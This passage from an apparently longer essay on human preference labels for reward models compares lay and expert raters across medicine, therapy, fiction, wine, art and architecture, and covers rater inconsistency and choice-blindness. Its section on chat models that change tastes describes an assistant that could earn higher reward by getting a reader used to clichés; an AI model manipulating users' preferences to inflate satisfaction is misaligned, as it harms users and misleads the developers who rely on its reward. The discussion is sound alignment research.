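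Physicians rated the most accurate of the three models about half a point above the least accurate, but laypeople trusted all three almost equally. A label that records only how trustworthy an answer sounds would therefore give a reward model little information about which model is more accurate. Physicians thought GPT-5's answers were the most accurate and complete, but laypeople found them the hardest to understand.

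The same tension appeared among GPT-5's own answers, where laypeople tended to find an answer harder to follow the more accurate or complete physicians judged it. Both qualities had a correlation of about −0.37 with ease of understanding. This fits Gârbacea's point that experts and novices need different explanations. A physician who always chose the most complete answer would push a chat model towards text that patients struggle to follow.

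Laypeople and physicians also agreed in some respects. Laypeople's ratings of how clearly the answers explained what to do ranked the models in the same order as physicians' accuracy ratings, with a slightly wider spread. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but the correlation was close to zero for GPT-5's answers. Afolabi and colleagues describe the two groups as generally aligned.

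That description is hard to test, because the groups answered different questions. The laypeople did not rate accuracy, the physicians did not rate how easy the answers were to follow, and neither group chose between answers. The study was also small, and about two of its 45 correlations would look significant by chance. The researchers limited the length of Claude's answers, which may explain some of its low marks for completeness. The ratings show that accuracy and ease can diverge, but not how often a physician and a patient would choose different answers.

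### Users and therapists

Users and professionals agreed much more closely on answers to mental-health questions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, used 90 questions from Counsel Chat, an online forum where licensed therapists reply to the public. They paired a therapist's reply to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 users and 23 licensed therapists rated replies to a few questions each, without being told that a machine had written any of them. Both groups rated whether each reply was clear, answered the question, and was supportive and respectful, and how much they liked it overall. The therapists also judged whether each reply was professionally acceptable.

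Users and therapists both rated the machines' replies higher on every measure, including the therapists' measure of professional acceptability. The users' results are very unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 23 therapists, many of their results are not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Both groups also preferred human help. About three quarters of users would rather take a mental-health question to a human therapist than to a language model. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. A rating of one reply evidently doesn't capture everything people care about when they choose where to get help.

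Agreement between lay and expert raters doesn't prove them right, since the same features may have impressed both groups. The AI replies were longer than the therapists', used a wider vocabulary and had a more positive tone. The therapists wrote on a public message board, where they may have taken less care than they would with their own patients. Wang and colleagues caution that a poorly rated reply might still help more than a better-rated one, because they measured how replies came across, not whether they helped anyone.

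### Errors that raters miss

Lay and expert raters can also disagree because only some of them notice an answer's mistakes. The two main experiments date from 2023, when chatbots' errors were easier to spot, and neither used specialists. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of about 50 or 100 words to 40 general questions, some of the answers correct and others with deliberate errors. One flawed answer, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

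Wu and Aji had 377 crowd workers compare the answers in pairs and 20 people they call experts judge a sample of 200 pairs. These experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but had no special knowledge of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and work like the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale.

| Pair of answers | Crowd's Elo ratings | Experts' Elo ratings | Predicted score of the correct answer |
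|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct against long with major errors | 1091 and 1025 | 1162 and 892 | Crowd 59%, experts 83% |
| Short and correct against long with major errors | 970 and 1025 | 1029 and 892 | Crowd 42%, experts 69% |

Crowd raters slightly preferred a long answer with serious mistakes to a short correct one, while the experts clearly preferred the correct one. A reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn to rank these two answers in the wrong order. The experts' ratings rest on far fewer comparisons and are less precise.

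Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could answer. It takes no expertise to see that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, so the crowd's failure probably owed more to hurried reading than to ignorance. As in the graduate students' check of Chatbot Arena's votes, the gap reflects differences in care and education more than in professional training. Even careful lay raters would lack the knowledge to judge an answer about drug interactions.

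Wu and Aji also tested a remedy like Coyne's, asking raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Crowd raters still scored short answers with major errors almost as high for accuracy as short correct ones (955 against 963). Asking about accuracy directly doesn't help if raters don't check the facts, so a developer who splits the question also needs raters who will.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident.

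A different set of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality. Their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether raters liked the confident tone or whether better answers also sounded more confident. The "experts" in this study were the researchers, who knew what they were testing, so their error counts are not a neutral standard. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

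These two experiments show how a reward model can learn to prefer wrong answers. In the earlier example of the wrong dose, raters who missed the error did harm only when they favoured the better-presented answer. The 2023 crowd workers had a similar bias, towards long and confident answers.

### What wins votes now

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed votes from the July 2026 release of Compar:IA's data, and their results suggest that presentation still matters to the public. Votes were associated overall with bold text and varied vocabulary. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 54% of otherwise even votes after one question, but only 51% after a longer conversation. For varied vocabulary, the figures were 54% and 53%.

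The difference may arise because bold text influences a first impression, while vocabulary becomes noticeable only through reading. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who vote at once. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore describe the difference between the two groups of votes without taking it as evidence that longer reading makes people ignore formatting.

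Bold text was associated with winning in all fourteen subjects examined. It was associated with winning an estimated 58% of otherwise even votes on health questions, against 55% across all subjects in the same analysis, although the estimates for individual subjects are imprecise. Length mattered much more among short answers than among long ones. This would make sense if voters were penalising answers that left something out, which is reasonable.

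Experts also respond to presentation. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a site like LMArena that admits only clinicians, who enter their own medical questions and choose between two models' answers. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences. Their preferences varied with the amount of bold text and the number of lists in an answer, even after accounting for which model wrote it. Length had no clear effect after accounting for the other features, and adjusting for style left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

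Clinicians in MedArena explained 153 of their choices in writing. About a third of these explanations praised depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Both answers may often have been correct, so this doesn't show that clinicians care less about accuracy. One clinician rejected an answer that had misidentified a feature of Alzheimer's disease in a tissue sample, a mistake that few lay raters would notice. MedArena had no lay raters, so it can't show whether formatting influences clinicians less than it influences the public.

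### Error, style and taste

When lay and expert raters disagree, the right response depends on the cause. A developer can often identify the cause by changing one thing and asking the raters again.

| Cause of the gap | A test | Clearest evidence | Labels to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | Point out the mistake and see whether lay raters switch | Crowd workers' ratings of long, wrong answers | Those of people who can check the facts and do so |
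| Surface style | Give both answers the same length and format | Bold text in public votes | Either group's, once the format is equal |
| Difference in taste or need | Correct the errors, equalise the format and see whether the gap remains | The slangy passage about Kant; ease against completeness in medical answers | Those of the people the answer is for, or of experts who judge on their behalf |

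The strongest reason to pay for experts is that they can catch errors lay raters miss, since the lay raters would presumably agree with them once they saw the mistake. The influence of surface style on lay raters is a weaker reason, because clinicians also seem to respond to formatting, and making the answers look alike may be cheaper than hiring experts. However, some formatting makes an answer easier to use, so removing all of it would also remove something readers have good reason to want.

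When lay raters and experts differ in taste or need, neither group's labels can replace the other's. Laypeople who want a simpler medical answer aren't making a mistake as long as that answer is safe, which physicians can check. Fiction has no equivalent of safety for experts to check, so the developer has to decide whether the model should write for general readers or for people with literary training.

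Style and taste can be hard to separate, as in the literary contest. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing and narrowed the gap between trained and general readers from 31 points to about 12. Attributing the 19-point reduction to surface style and the remaining 12 points to taste is rough at best, because fine-tuning also taught the model a particular author's voice, and the researchers used it for only 30 of the 50 authors.

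It is also hard to tell whether general readers tolerate clichés because of inexperience or taste. If Hume was right that showy work soon loses its appeal, they would come to share some of the trained readers' objections if they read more, and their present choices would reflect inexperience. If they read widely and still didn't mind the clichés, the difference would be one of taste.

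## What training in a practice does to preferences

If Hume is right that reading more would bring general readers' tastes closer to those of trained readers, a developer could treat an expert's label as the choice a lay rater would make after more experience. Learning from experts would then be a way of learning from users. This argument depends on whether training changes what people prefer, and on whether the change improves their judgement or only replaces one taste with another.

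### Three explanations of an acquired taste

Few people enjoy very bitter beer at first, but many come to love it. On Hume's and MacIntyre's view, experience reveals qualities the beer had all along. Psychologists have a simpler explanation, the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often, even if they don't remember encountering them.

In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a social explanation of taste. In surveys of French people in the 1960s, he found that tastes in music, pictures and food varied with class and schooling. For example, university teachers were much more likely to name Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourites than manual workers, who more often named *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people absorb such tastes from family and school, experience them as natural and use them to set themselves apart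 from others. On this account, someone who learns to love bitter beer has learned what beer enthusiasts admire.

| Explanation | Good works, after more experience | Poor works, after more experience | Experts from rival schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience reveals quality | People like them more | People like them less | Mostly agree |
| Exposure breeds liking | People like them more | People like them more | Agree if they have met the same works |
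| Training teaches a group's taste | People like them more if the group admires them | People like them less if the group looks down on them | Disagree where their schools do |

Within a single school, it is hard to tell whether training has revealed quality or taught the group's taste, because the school's members usually decide which works count as good. We would expect experts to agree with each other in either case.

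### A model of reviewers' experience

The largest body of evidence comes from review websites. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, collected 15 million ratings from two beer sites (BeerAdvocate and RateBeer), the wine site CellarTracker, and Amazon's pages for films and fine foods. They started with a standard recommender system, which predicts the rating that user u will give to item i:

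predicted rating = α + β(u) + β(i) + γ(u) · γ(i)

Here α is the overall average, β(u) is how generously the user rates, and β(i), the item's bias term, is how much people in general like the item. The last term measures how well the item suits this user. If the average is 3.5 stars, a generous user might add 0.2, a popular beer 0.4 and a good match 0.1, for a prediction of 4.2.

This formula ignores time, so McAuley and Leskovec added experience as follows:

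1. They set up five copies of the recommender, one for each level of experience, and gave each copy its own values for every term.
2. They assigned each of a user's ratings to one of the five levels. A user's level could rise or stay the same over time but never fall. Some users start at level 5, and others never leave level 1.
3. For each user, an algorithm found the sequence of levels that gave the smallest prediction errors while obeying this rule.
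4. They refitted the five recommenders to the ratings now assigned to them, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring levels.
5. They repeated the last two steps until the levels stopped changing.

An item's acquired-taste score is its bias term for experts (level 5) minus its bias term for beginners (level 1). A positive score means experts like the item more than beginners do.

The model infers levels without labels identifying the experts, by finding the steadily rising quantity that best predicts people's ratings. McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge that "experience" is their interpretation of this quantity, and they don't claim that experts rate more accurately. Because levels can't fall, the model can't represent someone who tires of strong ale and goes back to lager.

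Still, the model's mean squared error on users' most recent ratings was on average 14% lower than the standard recommender's, and 10% lower than that of a version in which the whole community changed together. Users at the same experience level gave similar ratings even when they had written their reviews years apart, which suggests that people's tastes change with their own experience as well as with current fashion.

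### Beer, wine and films

Beginners rated almost all lagers higher than experts did, while experts gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales. The difference was as much as half a star out of five for some beers, but smaller when averaged over whole types of drink.

| Site | Type of drink | Bias among beginners | Bias among experts | Acquired-taste score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RateBeer | Pale lager | −0.519 | −0.630 | −0.111 |
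| RateBeer | Double India pale ale | 0.260 | 0.294 | +0.034 |
| RateBeer | Unblended lambic, a sour Belgian beer | 0.135 | 0.240 | +0.105 |
| CellarTracker | Zinfandel | −0.066 | −0.111 | −0.045 |
| CellarTracker | Champagne | 0.080 | 0.193 | +0.113 |

On average, beginners rate double India pale ale 0.78 stars higher than pale lager, and experts rate it 0.92 stars higher. McAuley and Leskovec found more generally that experts rated the most popular items more generously than beginners did and the least popular more harshly, but they found no items that one group liked and the other disliked. If the two groups compared these beers in pairs, they would usually choose the same one. In the contest between prompted chatbots and trained writers, however, trained and general readers preferred opposite passages.

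Experts' extra enthusiasm for popular items was clearest for Amazon films and RateBeer's beers, weaker for fine foods and BeerAdvocate, and absent for CellarTracker's wines. McAuley and Leskovec think the film data contain a wider range of people, since anyone who joins a beer site probably knows something about beer. They don't conclude that films take more expertise than wine. Part of the pattern may also come from how popularity is measured. On most of the sites the highest expertise level contains the most ratings, so experts strongly influence which items count as popular.

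Experts agreed with each other about the same products more than beginners did, and the model could predict experts' ratings more easily. On three of the five sites, however, users one level below the top were the least predictable. Tastes may be least settled just before someone becomes an expert, which would make half-trained raters a poor compromise between cheap lay labels and expensive expert ones.

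The harsher ratings for unpopular products are evidence against mere exposure, since experienced drinkers have probably drunk plenty of pale lager and like it less than beginners do. The ratings fit the other two explanations. McAuley and Leskovec point out that newcomers to a review site have to learn its habits, such as hardly ever giving a wine less than 85 out of 100. Experts may agree partly because they have read one another's reviews. The two beer sites had very similar lists of acquired tastes, which is some evidence of a standard that doesn't depend on either site, but their members may belong to much the same beer culture.

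### Trained and untrained wine drinkers

People who rate wine on a review site know what they are drinking and often what it cost. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports on 17 tastings in the United States where neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. The 506 volunteers tried wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each one bad, okay, good or great, scored 1 to 4, before discussing it with anyone. They gave 6,175 ratings. About 12% of them had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

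Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, Goldstein and colleagues' model predicted that untrained tasters would rate the more expensive one four points lower on a 100-point scale and trained tasters would rate it seven points higher. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095).

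Trained tasters were also harsher on cheap wine. For a $10 bottle, the model's predicted ratings are 2.23 from untrained tasters and 2.10 from trained ones. For a $100 bottle they are 2.12 and 2.30, and the two groups' ratings are equal at about $26. Around 80% of the ratings were for wines costing between $6 and $15, so training was associated with lower ratings for most of the wines in the experiment. If those ratings reflect enjoyment and not just stricter marking, learning about wine makes it less enjoyable for people who mostly drink cheap bottles.

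These effects are small next to the differences between individuals. Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. The comparison also can't show that training changed anyone's taste, because people with sensitive palates may be more likely to take wine courses. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from an acquired taste or an innate ability.

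The blind tasting does not rule out group taste either. Hiding the label removes the temptation to praise a famous wine, but someone who has learned what wine experts admire can still recognise those qualities by flavour. Price is also an imperfect measure of quality, because experts influence it. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's scores raised the price of Bordeaux.

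They also describe experiments by Weil in which tasters tried to pick the odd glass out of three, two of which held the same wine. When the wines differed only in vintage, one praised by a critic and the other panned, tasters succeeded 41% of the time, against 33% by guessing. Those who could tell the vintages apart were about as likely to prefer the bad one as the good one. So people who notice a difference between wines don't necessarily prefer the one experts prefer. Similarly, an expert may show lay raters every relevant feature of two stories without changing their choices.

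### Paintings and repeated exposure

Mere exposure is easier to study experimentally than training because a researcher can control how often people see something. Cutting (2003) paired 66 Impressionist works with others by the same artist, similar in style and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each image, he and an assistant counted its reproductions in Cornell University's library books. They found 4,232 reproductions in total, in 980 books.

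When shown pairs of images, students preferred the one reproduced more often 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. The figure was the same whether or not they had taken an art history course. Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less Impressionist art, chose the more reproduced image only 51% of the time. This counts against the idea that the famous paintings are better in a way anyone can see, though Hume wouldn't expect young children to be good judges.

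Cutting then tried to change students' preferences. Over 21 lectures, he showed a class the less reproduced image of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without saying anything about them. The class later chose the more reproduced image 48% of the time, compared with 57% for an earlier class that hadn't seen the images in lectures. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the more reproduced image was 0.28 ahead in the earlier class and 0.08 behind in this one.

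All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists, so he couldn't tell whether exposure also makes people like bad art. Meskin, Moore and colleagues tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, an experiment they describe in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013). They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images out of 10. Students liked a Kinkade less the more often they had seen it.

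The Tennessee announcement reports no significant change in how much students liked Millais's paintings, while the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that they liked them more. Meskin compares Kinkade's work to a badly made pint of ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip. On that reading, repeated viewing helped the students see garish colours and hackneyed imagery they had missed at first.

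In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replies that one bad artist can't represent all bad art, and that a proper test would need at least two good and two bad artists from the same period. He also notes that people can tire of things they see too often. But he accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art, and says he never denied that quality matters.

The choice of bad art is a further problem. Meskin and colleagues considered using the painter Armen Eloyan in a follow-up experiment, but dropped him when, after a while, they began to like his pictures. They reasoned that if the pictures were bad, they should have come to like them less. Choosing bad art by this rule almost guarantees the finding that people like bad art less over time, a weakness shared by Mill's test of higher pleasures.

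Belke and colleagues (2015) found that people came to like challenging portraits more after repeatedly evaluating them, but not after merely seeing them repeatedly. Raters repeatedly evaluate answers, so their work could change their tastes more than ordinary chatbot use would.

People who read chatbot prose every day may come to like it through exposure alone, in which case their labels will reward the style that models already have, or they may notice its faults and tire of it. Chatbot Arena's voters have become harder to please over time, but they have also seen better models, so we can't tell from their votes whether they have tired of the style.

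### Architects and the public

Architects learn their tastes over years of formal study. In *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002) had architects and laypeople rate 42 large contemporary buildings for beauty and for qualities such as clarity, friendliness and originality. The researchers also scored 59 physical features of each building. The two groups interpreted the same features differently, so a feature that made a building seem friendly or original to one group might not do so to the other. The trained and lay readers of the passage about Kant disagreed in the same way.

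Training may also make it harder to predict other people's judgements. Brown and Gifford, in *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, asked 33 practising architects to predict how the public would rate buildings. The architects predicted badly because they couldn't put aside their own ideas of what makes a building complex or original, for example. The most accurate architects were those whose own judgements related to these qualities in much the same way as the public's. This is a problem for developers who ask experts to guess which answer a novice would choose.

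Comparisons of architecture students partly show how the difference arises. At one school, students began using more abstract ideas to judge buildings after the end of their second year. Researchers who interviewed 15 students from each year at two British schools found that students' standards reflected partly the profession's taste and partly the outlook of their own school. The standards common to both schools could reflect quality that people learn to see through training, or a taste that both schools teach. The standards that differed between the schools fit Bourdieu's explanation better.

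### Changed people or different people

Experts and novices can have different preferences even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose 100 people join a beer site and 40 of them like bitter beer. Three quarters of those 40 stay, but a quarter of the other 60 do, because most of the site's members talk about bitter beer. The site now has 45 experienced members, of whom 30, or 67%, like bitter beer. A researcher who compared these members with newcomers might conclude that experience had taught the members to like it.

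McAuley and Leskovec found signs of this kind of sorting. Users who later left the sites had gained experience more slowly than those who stayed. Their model follows the same people for years, which partly guards against the problem. But it classes as experts some people who had expert tastes from their first review, and the acquired-taste score pools them with people whose tastes changed.

| Evidence | Whom it compares | What else could explain the result |
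|---|---|---|
| Review sites | The same users over time, and users who arrived with expert tastes | Users learn the site's habits, and those with other tastes leave |
| Blind wine tastings | Trained and untrained drinkers, at one time | People with unusual palates choose to train |
| Cutting's lectures | Two classes in different years | The classes differed in some other way |
| Kinkade and Millais | Paintings that students saw more or less often | Something particular to Kinkade |
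| Ratings of buildings | Architects and the public, at one time | People with unusual tastes choose architecture |
| Architecture schools | Different students in each year of study | Students who don't fit in leave |

The experiments that controlled what people saw tested exposure, which is only a small part of training. In the studies of real training, people chose whether to train. None of the studies randomly assigned people to learn a practice and compared their blind judgements before and after, so it remains uncertain how much of an expert's preference comes from training. The same uncertainty applies to the trained readers of fiction, who chose to apply to writing programmes and were admitted.

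### Which self to believe

Suppose a woman who loved thrillers takes a course in modern fiction and now finds most thrillers dull. If she labelled the same two stories before and after the course, her labels would conflict, and a developer would have to choose between them.

Mill would trust the later self, who has experienced both kinds of reading. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason for caution in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Every friend who has done it is delighted and recommends it, but their delight may be a result of the change. Before the change, a person can't know what being a vampire is like, so they can't compare the two lives in the usual way. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether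 they want to find out who they would become.

Paul's example of people who are glad they became vampires shows why an expert can't settle a disagreement by saying "you would agree with me if you had my training". The claim may be true of a good literary education, but it may be equally true of indoctrination. Paul's argument doesn't favour the person's earlier self either, since before the training they knew even less about one of the options.

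Agnes Callard offers a way to give the later self more authority in some cases. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work to acquire a value they only partly grasp. A student in a music appreciation class may struggle to stay awake through a symphony and promise herself chocolate at the end. She resembles MacIntyre's child who plays chess for candy, except that she already suspects the music is worth more than she can hear in it and wants to become someone who hears it. Callard argues that such a person's reasons go beyond her present taste, and that the self she is trying to become sets the standard for her efforts.

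If this is right, an aspiring writer has reason to defer to expert raters because she is trying to learn what they know. Someone who wants an entertaining story for a train journey has much less reason to. Two users who type the same request for a short story may therefore need different raters to judge the responses.

### Chat models that change people's tastes

Readers may also change because of the chat model itself. McAuley and Leskovec wondered whether a recommender should offer people products they will like today or a sequence that would help them become experts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. If an AI system can change those preferences, training it to satisfy people may reward it for making them easier to satisfy.

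Suppose that an assistant writes stories for the same reader for a year. The reader's earlier and later selves score the stories out of 10:

| What the assistant does | Earlier self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps writing the thrillers the reader first asked for | 7 | 7 |
| Gradually introduces more demanding fiction | 5 | 9 |
| Gradually gets the reader used to clichés | 3 | 10 |

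If the score of the reader's later self counts, the assistant does best by getting the reader used to clichés, but if the earlier self's score counts, it should keep writing thrillers and never help the reader develop. A developer might allow a change only if both selves prefer it to no change, but that would rule out the demanding fiction as well. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and found that each one either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious.

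Ordinary RLHF gives a chat model little incentive to plan changes to users' preferences, because the reward model scores one answer at a time. The risk is greater if a company rewards a model for satisfying users over months. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight, meant to reduce flattery, could lead it to do this, and so to reward the assistant for lowering a reader's standards.

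Neither score separates the demanding fiction from the clichés, because the earlier self dislikes both and the later self likes both. Callard's account distinguishes them by whether the reader was trying to acquire the new taste. Someone who asks for help learning to enjoy Virginia Woolf has invited the change, unlike someone who slowly stops noticing clichés. A developer could therefore let a model stretch people's tastes only when they ask, and have it tell them when it is doing so. But requests are weaker evidence after a year of conversations, because the assistant may have influenced what the reader wants to learn.

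## How consistent raters are, with themselves and with each other

Training in a practice changes people's preferences over years, but raters also contradict themselves within days. If someone would choose the other answer next week, it is unclear which choice a reward model should learn. People who favour expert raters may hope that professionals contradict themselves less than the public does and agree with each other more. Most preference datasets can't settle this, because their raters rarely answer the same question twice.

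### Four kinds of response

In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They think raters do this too, and they sort raters' responses into four types, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale.

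| Type of response | What lies behind it | Main test | Example: one person's scores for the same answer | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Ask again later | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever is salient | Reword the question without changing its meaning | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
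| Measurement artefact | Haste, or confusion about the task | Reverse the order of the answers; look for scores that make no sense | An answer that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Passes the other tests, and fits the rater's answers to related questions | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

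None of these tests detects a rater who consistently interprets the question differently from other raters. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### The same thing scored twice

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

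These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer the answer more on one day than another, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified this way. It also matters little to a developer if raters have no stable view of a greeting. Because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, the proportions can't show how common inconsistency is. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) differed by 15 points or more.

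Inconsistency matters more in judgements of harm. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded version.

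Such large gaps were rare (5%) for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and common (24%) for the reactor requests. The wording also shifted the group's average, which was 80 for one reactor prompt and 65 for the other. Most raters probably didn't know enough about reactors to see that the requests were equivalent. A nuclear engineer might have seen it, which is a reason to use experts for this kind of judgement.

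### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each rater's ratings of prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of a rater's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings, and counted raters with high ratios as inconsistent.

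This measure penalises some sensible people. Someone who thinks one question about self-harm is dangerous and another is a plea for help should give them very different ratings. The prompts are also unusual, because the dataset's creators looked for ones that would split raters, and a nearly tied vote is easy to flip.

The 18.6% may also combine two comparisons. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels were drawn only from the steadier half of the raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less steady half. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts. If the 18.6% comes from this sum, removing the less steady half changed about 11% of verdicts.

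The direction of the change is more informative than its size. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so a developer who kept only consistent raters would make a chat model stricter without having decided to. A measure of consistency can't show whether the stricter raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

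One recommendation is to have raters repeat 5% to 8% of their items, ideally in a later session. On a $5,000 labelling job, repeating 5% would cost about $250. Screening raters beforehand would be difficult, because age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

### Three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant, and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

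| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With so few people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. But the users were judging answers to their own questions, so this should be a favourable test of the view that users know what they want. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 673 pairs.

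A repeat rate of 68% can occur even when every preference is real. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people choose with some randomness. If someone picks answer A 80% of the time whenever they see a pair, two of their choices will match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. By the same reasoning, and ignoring ties, the strong preferences fit a person who picks the favourite 85% of the time, and the slight ones a person who picks it 71% of the time, which correspond to reward gaps of 1.70 and 0.88. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference like this can be defensible, as long as the variation comes from weighing real considerations and not from irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

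Random variation also averages out, so a pool of labels can be very stable even if the individual raters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its raters' choices into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of at least 0.966 out of 1.

Averaging doesn't help when something pushes everyone in the same direction, as the wording of the reactor prompts did. The order in which answers appear can do this too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges change their verdict when two answers swap places. On complex tasks, human judges did so about a third of the time.

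Some people also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the three gaps between scores must add up to zero and so can't all be positive. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

### A choice the rater never made

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly replaces their choice. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this in preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had used for RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed an answer as the one the person had picked and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, it was the answer the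 person had rejected.

The 50 raters noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 raters missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation described | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original choice contained |
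| The substituted answer | 42 (21%) | Praise for "a clear list of steps" that only the substitute contained |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

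The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices when the swap happened, and ordinary labelling platforms don't swap answers. Wu's page also hid the alternative, which many professional platforms keep on screen. Nine of the participants who never objected described the manipulation afterwards, so some may have noticed the swap and assumed the website was faulty. More than a third of the explanations still fitted the original choice, so people hadn't simply forgotten what they liked.

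The result casts more doubt on the reasons raters give. In one in five explanations, the person defended an answer they had just rejected. A company that asks its contractors to justify each choice in writing may be collecting arguments they came up with after choosing.

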